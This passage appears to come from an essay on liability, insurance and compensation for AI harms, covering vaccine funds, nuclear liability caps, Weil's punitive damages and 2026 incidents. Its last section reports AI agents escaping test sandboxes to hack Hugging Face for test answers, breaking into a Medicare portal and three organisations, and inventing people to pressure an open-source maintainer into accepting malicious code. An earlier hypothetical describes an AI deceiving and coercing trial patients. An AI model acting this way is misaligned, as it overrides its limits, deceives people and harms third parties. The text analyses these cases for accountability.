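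The RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in 2025, would shield AI developers that publish certain information about their systems. Clients and patients generally could not sue these developers over mistakes made while a doctor, lawyer or other professional was using the system. The professional would remain liable, but only for falling short of professional standards, and the claimant would still have to prove causation in the ordinary way. The 1986 vaccine law also shielded companies, but in exchange it gave injured people a compensation fund, which the RISE Act does not.

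### A missed cancer

Suppose a hospital uses an approved AI system to read lung scans. The system labels a small shadow on a woman's scan as harmless, and her doctor accepts the result. Ten months later she learns that she has cancer and it has spread, and she dies within five years.

The hospital had a good reason to use the system. Radiologists working alone missed 60 of every 1,000 cancers, and with the system they miss 40. But some of those 40 are cancers that a radiologist working alone would have caught. If the woman's cancer was one of these, she died because of a change that saved other patients, and the moral argument for sharing losses applies directly to her family.

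Her family would struggle in court. The doctor relied on a system that outperforms her colleagues, and the developer can point to the same record. Even if somebody was negligent, the family would have to show that the delay caused the death. Imagine that 20 percent of patients like her die within five years after prompt treatment, and 35 percent after a ten-month delay. If the delay never saves anyone, the chance that it made the difference in her case is:

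(0.35 − 0.20) ÷ 0.35 = 0.43

With a probability of 43 percent, the claim fails in a court that requires more than 50 percent. It would also fail in the vaccine programme as a claim for an unlisted injury.

A fund could adopt a table and presume causation whenever independent radiologists can see the tumour on the original scan and the diagnosis comes within, say, 18 months. The fund could rebut the presumption by showing that the cancer had spread before the first scan. Alternatively, it could pay in proportion to the odds of causation, as a British scheme for radiation workers does. According to Cranor, the scheme pays a quarter of a full award when the chance that radiation caused the disease is between 20 and 30 percent, half between 30 and 40 percent, three-quarters between 40 and 50 percent, and the full amount above that. On that scale, the family would receive three-quarters of a full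 award.

A fee on each scan could provide the money. If the system read a million scans a year and caused 40 injuries with an average award of $300,000, the total would be $12 million, or $12 a scan. The fee for a rival system that caused twice as many injuries per scan would be $24, which would give its developer a reason to improve it. The hospital would need to keep the equivalent of a vaccination record, listing each recommendation, the software version that produced it and what the doctor did in response.

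### General-purpose AI

A no-fault fund like those for vaccine injuries would work less well for general-purpose AI. Vaccine experts recommend that people accept the risks of a new vaccine, but no public body has done the same for a frontier model. Fraud victims can seldom tell whether AI was involved, so a fund that paid only for AI fraud would spend much of its time trying to answer that unanswerable question. Paying for all fraud would avoid this problem, but the fund would no longer be specific to AI.

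Jin Yoshikawa's *Sharing the Costs of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes universal no-fault insurance for personal injuries in the United States. A victim would have to show that she had been injured, but not that AI was responsible. The insurance would help people whom AI injured in untraceable ways, but it would also cover accidents that had nothing to do with AI. It would not cover purely financial losses, and developers would have little reason to reduce the risk they created unless they paid a separate charge based on it.

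A similar fund for AI could also be too small. Vaccine injuries occur a few at a time, so a small tax can cover them. A single disaster costing $100 billion, one of the thresholds for a catastrophe in Saeri and colleagues' survey, would cost more than twenty times what the vaccine trust holds. Nuclear accidents can be that costly, and governments have responded by requiring operators to carry insurance and capping what they owe.

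## Nuclear accident liability and its proposed use for AI catastrophes

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because a single accident could have bankrupted them, and no insurer would sell a policy large enough to cover the worst case. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires reactor owners to insure the public against accidents up to a ceiling and frees them from liability above it. Some legal writers want a similar law for frontier AI, while others think a ceiling would weaken developers' main financial reason to be careful.

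### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

Owners must buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site. If an accident does more than $500 million of damage to the public, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme share the excess, even if their own reactors are thousands of miles away. They can owe up to about $158 million per reactor, and 95 reactors take part. If a court finds that claims may exceed the fund, the owners also pay a surcharge of up to 5 percent, or about $7.9 million per reactor. The ceiling is therefore:

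$500 million + 95 × ($158 million + $7.9 million) = about $16.3 billion

Ordinary insurance provides only the first $500 million. Reactor owners would have to pay the rest after an accident, but no more than about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full sum could take over six years.

The owners owe nothing above the ceiling. Congress has committed to consider whether victims need further relief, but not to pay any particular amount. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a similar structure for AI and describes the government as the third layer of the nuclear scheme. However, victims have no insurance policy to claim on at that level. After the most serious accidents, owners must give up most legal defences, including the defence that nobody was negligent. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

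The Act's best-known test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom returned what they had not spent. The insurers also paid lost wages to more than 600 people and families, and later settled a class action. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million by 2003, less than the $140 million of private insurance available at the time of the accident, so the owners of other reactors did not have to contribute.

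### What Fukushima has cost

The meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011 did far more damage. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable without proof of negligence and sets no limit on that liability, but it required Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) to carry only 120 billion yen of cover for the site. In August 2026 TEPCO (2026) reported that it had received 188.9 billion yen under its indemnity contracts with the government and 11,552.4 billion yen in grants from a state-backed fund. It said its compensation payments were about to exceed the total of these amounts.

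Those payments come to about 11.7 trillion yen, or $74 billion at 159 yen to the dollar, which is about four and a half times the American ceiling. The gap would be wider at the exchange rates in the years after the accident, when the yen was stronger. According to Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026), TEPCO expects to pay 13.67 trillion yen in total.

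The total includes decontamination, so the comparison is less exact. But TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) show that individuals alone had received about 4 trillion yen ($25 billion) by April 2025. That amount would also have exceeded the American ceiling.

Unlimited liability did not enable TEPCO to pay. In April 2026 the stock market valued the company at about 1 trillion yen, less than a tenth of what it had paid out. The government kept TEPCO in business by advancing the money, which the government is recovering over decades from TEPCO and other nuclear utilities, and so largely from their customers. Some victims are still in court. In September 2026 an Osaka court awarded 103 of 221 plaintiffs a total of about 90 million yen, or roughly $5,500 each (Jiji Press, *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*, 2026).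 The court held TEPCO liable regardless of negligence but did not hold the government responsible.

### The case for and against a ceiling

Shrader-Frechette objects that a ceiling leaves victims to bear any loss above it. If a US accident were as costly as Fukushima, the fund would cover about 22% of the losses, unless Congress voted for more. Critics of the Act also ask why an industry that calls such accidents almost impossible needs protection from paying for them. European victims could be worse off. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the minimum cover under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

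Defenders say that without a ceiling there would have been no industry and no guaranteed fund. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1978, when it reversed a lower court's ruling that the Act violated equal protection by making people near reactors bear a burden for everyone else's benefit. The Supreme Court reasoned that an assured fund was a fair substitute for the chance to collect damages from a utility that might be bankrupt.

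The need for a guaranteed fund is a good reason to require insurance, but it does not by itself justify the ceiling on liability. Congress could require the same $16.3 billion of cover and leave the owner liable for any damage beyond that. The ceiling makes a difference only if companies would refuse to run reactors without it, and in that case the neighbours would not need the fund because there would be no reactor. If the country wants the electricity enough to build the reactor anyway, taxpayers could promise to cover damage above the ceiling, since they share the benefit.

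### Trout's plan for AI insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) applies the nuclear liability model to Critical AI Occurrences, its term for events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Only the AI's developer would be liable, without proof of fault and up to a cap set by law. The developer would have to carry insurance for that liability.

Trout argues that liability is already capped in practice, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A legal cap well above that level, backed by compulsory insurance, would leave victims with more money. He also doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less.

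He gives another reason for compulsory insurance. The companies that move fastest are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay for the risk now, whatever they believe. Insurers would also have reason to supervise the companies they cover. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells reactor liability cover, sends engineers to inspect plants. Plant owners who belong to the industry's insurance mutual must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and once got a chief executive fired by telling his board about warnings that managers had ignored.

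This evidence is encouraging but hard to apply to AI. Nuclear inspectors know what a well-run reactor looks like, but insurers of frontier AI would have to learn what to inspect from the companies they insured.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify AI developers against risks too large for any insurer and charge them a fee for each large training run. The government once charged reactor owners for a similar indemnity, but it based the fee on a plant's power output, so an owner could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely. Trout would base the fee on experts' estimates of the danger, including estimates from the developers themselves.

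To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If the experts predict on average that 15 percent of them will put the risk of a disaster above 1 percent, and 30 percent actually do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee. Honest experts can still be wrong, however, and nobody can check their estimates of extinction risk against past cases.

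The government would spend the fees on safety research, matching developers' contributions by a formula that favours projects with many backers. In its basic form, the formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the project gets $4 million. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets $16 million:

(√1,000,000 + √1,000,000 + √1,000,000 + √1,000,000)² = 4,000² = 16,000,000

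Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes something closer to the shared pool of reactor owners. If one AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would pay the rest, each in proportion to its measured risk. They would then have a reason to watch one another and share safety tools. A reckless company might welcome the chance to pass on its losses, so Friedman would normally make it spend everything it had before its rivals paid. But the nuclear pool spreads the cost over 95 reactors, and there are only a few frontier developers. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and a bill that size would bankrupt all of them.

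### Weil's rule for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil starts from the problem that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which nobody could collect damages. He therefore wants courts to make developers pay for risking such disasters, even if none occurs. When a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked something much worse, courts would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss.

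His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When too few people volunteer, the system deceives and coerces patients into taking part, and the drug makes them ill. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, supposes that 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with an average cost of $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe was:

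0.002 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $2 billion

Each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

If the system also harms other people, the court has to divide the $2 billion among them. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for one plaintiff's share, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*c* ÷ *C*) × (*e* ÷ *E*)

*N* is the expected cost of the uninsurable catastrophe, *c* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C* is the total loss that courts can make the developer pay for. The elasticity *e* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *e* is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10 percent, *e* is 0.2. *E* is the average elasticity for all the injuries.

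Suppose the same system also makes bookkeeping mistakes that cost other customers $40 million, which brings *C* to $50 million. Deceiving patients is closely related to the behaviour that might cause a catastrophe, so give it an elasticity of 0.8, and give the bookkeeping mistakes 0.1. Weighted by the size of the losses, the average is 0.24. The punitive damages are then:

Patients: $2 billion × (10 ÷ 50) × (0.8 ÷ 0.24) = $1.33 billion

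Bookkeeping customers: $2 billion × (40 ÷ 50) × (0.1 ÷ 0.24) = $0.67 billion

The patients suffered a fifth of the damage but receive two-thirds of the punitive damages, or about $13.3 million each. The developer therefore gains more by preventing deception than by correcting bookkeeping errors.

The result depends on how the court measures *C*. Weil defines *C* as the expected loss, but also says that in practice it would be the loss the system had actually caused. The two amounts differ if a near miss was unlikely. Suppose the system had only a one in ten chance of revealing its flaw in a smaller accident. If the court charges $2 billion when that happens, the developer expects to pay only $200 million, a tenth of the harm it risked. To make the developer expect to pay the full $2 billion, the court would have to charge $20 billion.

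Punitive damages for extinction risk soon become too large for any company to pay. At the $11.8 million per life used earlier for hazard pay, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of about $94 quadrillion. Punitive damages for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would therefore be $94 billion. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, Weil said that insurance policies tend to cover no more than around $10 billion. He accepts that an award could be too large to collect if the system had been extremely dangerous.

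Weil would therefore require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities increase. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor find enough capital to insure itself could not release the model. This closes much of the gap, but it also gives insurers a veto that the public does not have, which they would use to protect their own money.

### Objections and Weil's replies

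van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give tort law, the part of civil law under which injured people sue, a smaller role. Weil reports their view that it should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, because it handles very large harms poorly and may develop too slowly. He replies that a legislature could settle the rules in advance, and that developers would become more careful as soon as they expected to pay.

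Trout doubts that courts could apply Weil's rule. Accidents that reveal a larger danger may be hard to identify, juries would make erratic estimates of that danger, and a company might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to make its models safer. Weil answers that juries need only be right on average, and that regulators would have to estimate the same danger earlier and with less evidence. But the average will be wrong if juries share a bias. AI specialists and skilled forecasters also disagree widely about catastrophes, so an award could depend heavily on which kind of expert the jury believed.

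American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of more than nine times the victim's own loss will be constitutional. The multiple in Weil's clinical trial example is 200. Weil says that state courts could change the requirement of malice or recklessness but probably won't, and that a statute warning developers in advance might resolve the constitutional concern.

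Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the danger of a large one. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and relies on the elasticity term to make such efforts unprofitable. That works only if somebody can measure elasticity, and he admits that the measurement methods still need much work. His rule also fails if the most dangerous systems cause a catastrophe without warning.

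Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some important respects. Society relies on developers to discover the dangers of their own models, but a company that investigates those dangers may create evidence for people who later sue it. He concludes that governments or neutral experts must examine frontier models before anyone is harmed. Weil's rule partly addresses this problem because it also considers what a developer reasonably should have known. But a court would struggle to determine what an investigation that nobody carried out would have found.

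Weil rejects the Price-Anderson model that Trout recommends. He argues that regulators know how to make reactors safe, so the public loses little when the law caps their owners' liability. Nobody knows how to make highly capable AI safe, and he wants developers to bear the largest losses so that they look for a solution. In his view, a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to pay victims and not to prevent disasters. Trout's reply about solvency has some force, since a developer already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to fear a larger judgment. Weil's punitive damages avoid that problem only while the awards remain small enough for the developer to pay.

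### The law in October 2026

Earlier European Union product liability rules let member states cap a manufacturer's liability for a series of injuries from identical products. The revised rules, which take effect on 9 December 2026, remove that option. They cover death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence could matter a great deal when an AI model behaves in ways its developer did not expect.

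In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to sue for negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's behavior. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

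In the United States, no federal law assigns liability for an AI catastrophe, so victims would mostly rely on state tort law. To prove negligence, they would have to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil thinks this will be difficult while nobody knows how to make the most capable systems safe. A claim for defective design usually requires proof that a safer design was available, which is difficult for the same reason. Courts could instead treat training a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, and hold the developer liable however careful it was. Weil thinks courts should do this but does not expect them to.

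Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives injured people no new right to sue. Another law that took effect the same month bars companies from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Grande, 2026, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Weil warned in 2024 that courts might read federal safety rules as replacing ordinary injury claims unless Congress expressly preserved those claims.

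The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, published a model bill in July that would go further by making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. For five years after releasing a model's weights, a company would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or versions that others made from it. The bill would also void contracts that shift a developer's liability to its customers.

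### What insurers cover

Many business policies do not mention AI, so an insurer may have to pay for an AI accident that it did not consider when setting the premium. Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly, and since January 2026 they have been able to use standard wording, drafted by the data company Verisk, to remove generative AI from general liability policies. *AI Insurance Problem*, a post on an investors' forum, says that at least six major insurers have also filed their own exclusions, and that the main AI companies cap their liability to business customers at a year's fees. These contractual caps do not bind a stranger whom the AI injures.

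Other insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. A post from the Institute for Law & AI lists Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company among the start-ups competing to provide this cover or to help insurers price it. The post's author works for the last of these companies. Such policies can help a business whose AI system gives a customer bad advice, but a catastrophe is much harder to insure.

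*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sets out six criteria for an insurable risk, including that losses happen by chance, that the largest possible loss is limited, and that the insurer and the buyer can agree on a premium. Extinction does not meet the requirement for a limited loss. Even a much smaller disaster could affect thousands of policyholders at once if they all relied on the same model.

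CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on Price-Anderson. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the government could demand better security and more openness from developers in return. Such a backstop would protect victims of a large but survivable disaster better than most current policies do.

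### When nobody can pay

Every scheme that pays after the harm needs a solvent payer. In an American bankruptcy, injured people are usually paid after lenders whose loans are secured by the company's property. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* gives the example of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, which faced at least $40 trillion in potential claims. Bankruptcy also weakens deterrence because, as Weil points out in Noema, once a company would be ruined anyway, further harm makes no difference to its finances.

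Victims must also be able to show who caused their loss. Weil says his rule cannot deal with some indirect harms from AI. For example, Meta might publish a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI might respond by taking less care, and OpenAI's next release might injure someone. Meta's decision would have contributed to the injury, but no court would make Meta pay for it.

After extinction there would be no claimant, court or company. Trout notes that governments would be no more able to pay than developers. His fee could still discourage dangerous training runs, because developers would pay it beforehand. Weil's punitive damages could too, because developers would pay them to people injured in earlier accidents. Neither would compensate the people killed in the extinction.

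### Whether inability to pay makes the risk impermissible

The law sometimes forbids an activity before anyone is hurt because the person responsible could not pay for an accident. A driver may not use the road without insurance, and a company may not run a reactor without the coverage that the Price-Anderson Act requires. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should not be allowed to risk human extinction, because it could never pay for it.

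If a duty to compensate ruled out imposing any risk of death, it would also rule out driving, since no insurer can compensate a pedestrian who has died. Driving is permissible for some other reason, such as Hansson's fair exchange of risks and benefits, so a duty to compensate cannot by itself forbid imposing a risk of death.

It makes more sense to treat compensation as a condition of being allowed to act than as a duty to pay. If it were only a duty, a developer might argue that the duty would lapse after extinction, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. The developer would then owe a great deal for a moderate disaster but nothing for the worst one. Nozick treated compensation as a condition when he asked whether people may cross a boundary if they pay. A developer that cannot meet this condition needs another ground for permission, such as the consent of the people exposed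 or a sufficient advantage to each of them.

*Addressing Catastrophic Risks* takes a more permissive approach, arguing that in many cases societies should use liability, regulation and taxes to reduce catastrophic risks to an efficient level rather than try to eliminate them. One of its examples is deepwater drilling, which would often be undesirable to ban. After an oil spill, survivors can claim damages, vote for stricter rules and keep using the oil. No one could do any of this after human extinction, so an AI developer would need a stronger justification before imposing that risk.

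It must be stronger when the risk is larger. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, fewer than many ordinary products cause, while a 1 percent chance amounts to 80 million.

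## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026: exposed parties who were never asked

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute were training or testing agents when some of the agents entered, or tried to enter, other people's computer systems without anyone having asked the owners. Unlike the victims of an extinction, the people endangered can still claim compensation, and the organisations responsible can identify most of them.

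### Four incidents

In July, OpenAI tested how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in an environment it meant to keep isolated from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Outside reviewers found that about 700 agents took part, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

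Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, before the company knew who was behind it. Hugging Face went to the police, advised its users to replace their access tokens and apologised for any disruption. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it wrote again about stolen credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack.

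The Australian incident happened earlier but came to light later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

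OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that helped run the tests. In one test, the fictional company that the model had to attack shared its name with a real website.

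The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

The table compares the incidents, mostly from the testers' own accounts.

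| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Three organisations | Open-source maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was exposed | Hugging Face, its users, and the holders of four accounts on other services | Services Australia | Three unnamed organisations, and owners of other systems that ran a model's harmful code | The maintainer and other people on GitHub, the site hosting the project |
| Prior agreement | None | None beyond reading public statistics | None | None beyond considering proposed changes |
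| Date of the activity | 11–13 July | 19 June | From April | 25–28 July |
| When the tester knew | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July | 28 July |
| When the exposed party heard from the tester | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July for two; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July | Before AISI published its report |
| Known harm | Loss of credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories | Access to non-public files; no evidence of access to patient records | Loss of credentials; access to several hundred rows of data; harmful code on 15 systems | None found |
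| Repair or payment | Help with the investigation and access to OpenAI's models for defence | Offer of a briefing and evidence | Help with repairs | Removal of what the agents had left on GitHub |
| Main account | OpenAI | Information Age | Anthropic | AISI |

### The delay in Australia

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare access internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It found the incident during a review of "billions" of training and test runs, which helps explain why discovery took so long. It then waited 29 days to tell the Australian government.

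OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address where the public can report security problems. It described a "security vulnerability" and said its model had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office first heard of the incident nine days after the email.

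Australia was therefore responsible for some of the delay. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also ask why government systems had not detected the break-in (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). But if OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had taken the same five days, the agency would have confirmed the flaw by 17 August. For four weeks, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the server's owner did not know about, and a criminal could have found it too.

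OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, and Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations its models had entered. OpenAI may have taken longer to tell Services Australia because it wanted to check its findings first, to avoid wasting the agency's time with a false alarm. The apparent lack of serious harm in Australia is a poor excuse for the delay, because Services Australia knew what else was on the server and who depended on it, and so was better placed than OpenAI to judge whether the access mattered. A provisional warning would have let the agency start investigating.

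### What disclosure can do afterwards

People who are told about a risk only after it was imposed on them have lost the chance to refuse it, but they can still limit the damage by replacing stolen credentials or closing the security hole before someone else uses it. They can also object to further tests.

Disclosure matters for compensation too, because victims of a break-in may not know that it happened. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-in. Hugging Face did notice, but could not tell whose agents had attacked it. All three depended on the tester to tell them what had happened. The duty to notify is therefore unusually strong, since a tester that stays silent may escape every claim for compensation.

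How many people a tester must notify is less obvious. One of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one. Writing to all 9,000 would achieve little if the scan left nothing behind. But 15 systems ran the harmful code that another model had published, and their owners had good reason to want a warning. Anthropic traced one of these systems to a security company, which it counts among the three organisations. It also gave the site that had distributed the code the information needed to recognise it.

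A reasonable rule would require individual notice to anyone whose system an agent entered or altered, or whose information it took. For everyone else, the tester could publish an account detailed enough for them to check their own records. People who turned out to be unharmed would still deserve that account because, like the sleeping stranger in Smith's example, they have a complaint about being put at risk.

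Public disclosure also protects people whom the discloser never endangered. Anthropic found the break-ins by its models only because OpenAI had published its own. Otherwise, the affected organisations might still not know that a model had taken their credentials months earlier.

### Repair, payment and a lawsuit

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI announced repairs in their first statements on these tests, but none announced payments to the people affected. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was giving Hugging Face special access to its models for use in defence. During the attack, Hugging Face had tried to analyse the intruders' activity with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. OpenAI's attacking agents were running with reduced safeguards, so they faced fewer restrictions than Hugging Face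 did.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Jacobs explains in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that the computing power was for developers and researchers to build security tools. It would have been more a contribution to public defence than compensation for Hugging Face's own losses. Delangue could at least make his demand in front of a large audience, while the maintainer of a small software project has much less bargaining power.

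On 29 September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". It wants a court order that bars OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and requires safer development practices. Such an order would enforce what Calabresi and Melamed call a property rule, because OpenAI could not break in and pay afterwards.

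The order would not compensate Hugging Face, which did not bring the suit. The group says it was itself harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack. A court may doubt that this counts as an injury, since the group chose to do the work. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The incident has also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

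### Whether an unintended escape is a risk imposition

OpenAI and Anthropic say they did not intend any of this and that they test models before release to find out which safeguards the public needs. They switch safeguards off during tests because testers learn little about a model's ability to attack if it refuses to. OpenAI also says a model's tendency to compromise computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of ordinary ChatGPT.

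These are good reasons to test, but they do not show that outsiders had to bear the risk. Uber did not intend to hit Elaine Herzberg either, but it chose to run the test that put her at risk. An act can impose a risk even if the person responsible hopes no one is harmed. How wrong the act is depends partly on what that person knew, or should have known, about the danger.

OpenAI had the most warning before the Hugging Face attack. On 26 May an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing an internal service, and they advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the service. It made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet the next day, and the break-in at Hugging Face began three days later.

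OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, but says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not see their significance at the time. In its defense, OpenAI had also repaired the flaws it had found before the agents discovered another. Yet after watching agents exploit one unknown flaw, it had little basis for assuming there were no more. The lawsuit goes further, alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

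Anthropic's mistake was more like pointing a gun that one wrongly believes to be unloaded. It thought the agents had no internet access, and calls the result closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. But it had not checked the connection carefully, and it was running a very large number of tests. Six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If each run carried that chance independently, the chance of at least one break-in over 10,000 runs would be

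1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^10,000 = about 35 percent

The runs were not really independent, because four of the six hit the same organisation. The calculation still shows why a tester has to consider the whole programme, not just each run.

AISI had opened the internet connection itself, so no agent escaped. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. The activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly described the attack on Hugging Face. Agents took unsanctioned action in ten of the 122 runs. One of the ten involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one in five.

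AISI is a government body, so it has a better claim than a company to act for the public. But British voters could not consent on behalf of a maintainer in another country, and even a British maintainer could object that a mandate to test AI does not include permission to deceive him.

Anyone who runs later tests will find it harder to claim they did not know the risk. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* concludes that the risk is "no longer hypothetical" after the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

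### Could the testers have asked?

Owners of public websites invite people to read what they publish, and maintainers of open-source projects invite strangers to propose changes. Any tacit consent these invitations give to visits from AI agents covers only what the owners and maintainers have offered. The Medicare portal refused the agent's requests for certain information, and GitHub confirmed that the agents in AISI's test had broken its terms of service.

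OpenAI could have sought express consent from Hugging Face. Hugging Face was a foreseeable target because agents looking for missing files had searched its site in May and used other people's accounts there. Companies already hire security testers to attack their systems under contracts that specify what the testers may touch. OpenAI could have negotiated a similar contract, perhaps for a copy of Hugging Face's systems with no real data in it. But Hugging Face could not have consented for its users. During the attack, an agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one, and Hugging Face would have needed the dataset owner's permission to allow that.

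AISI could have set up an imitation software project and recruited people to play its maintainers. The recruits would have needed to agree that they might be deceived, but not to know when. The test would have been a little less realistic, but everyone involved would have been asked first.

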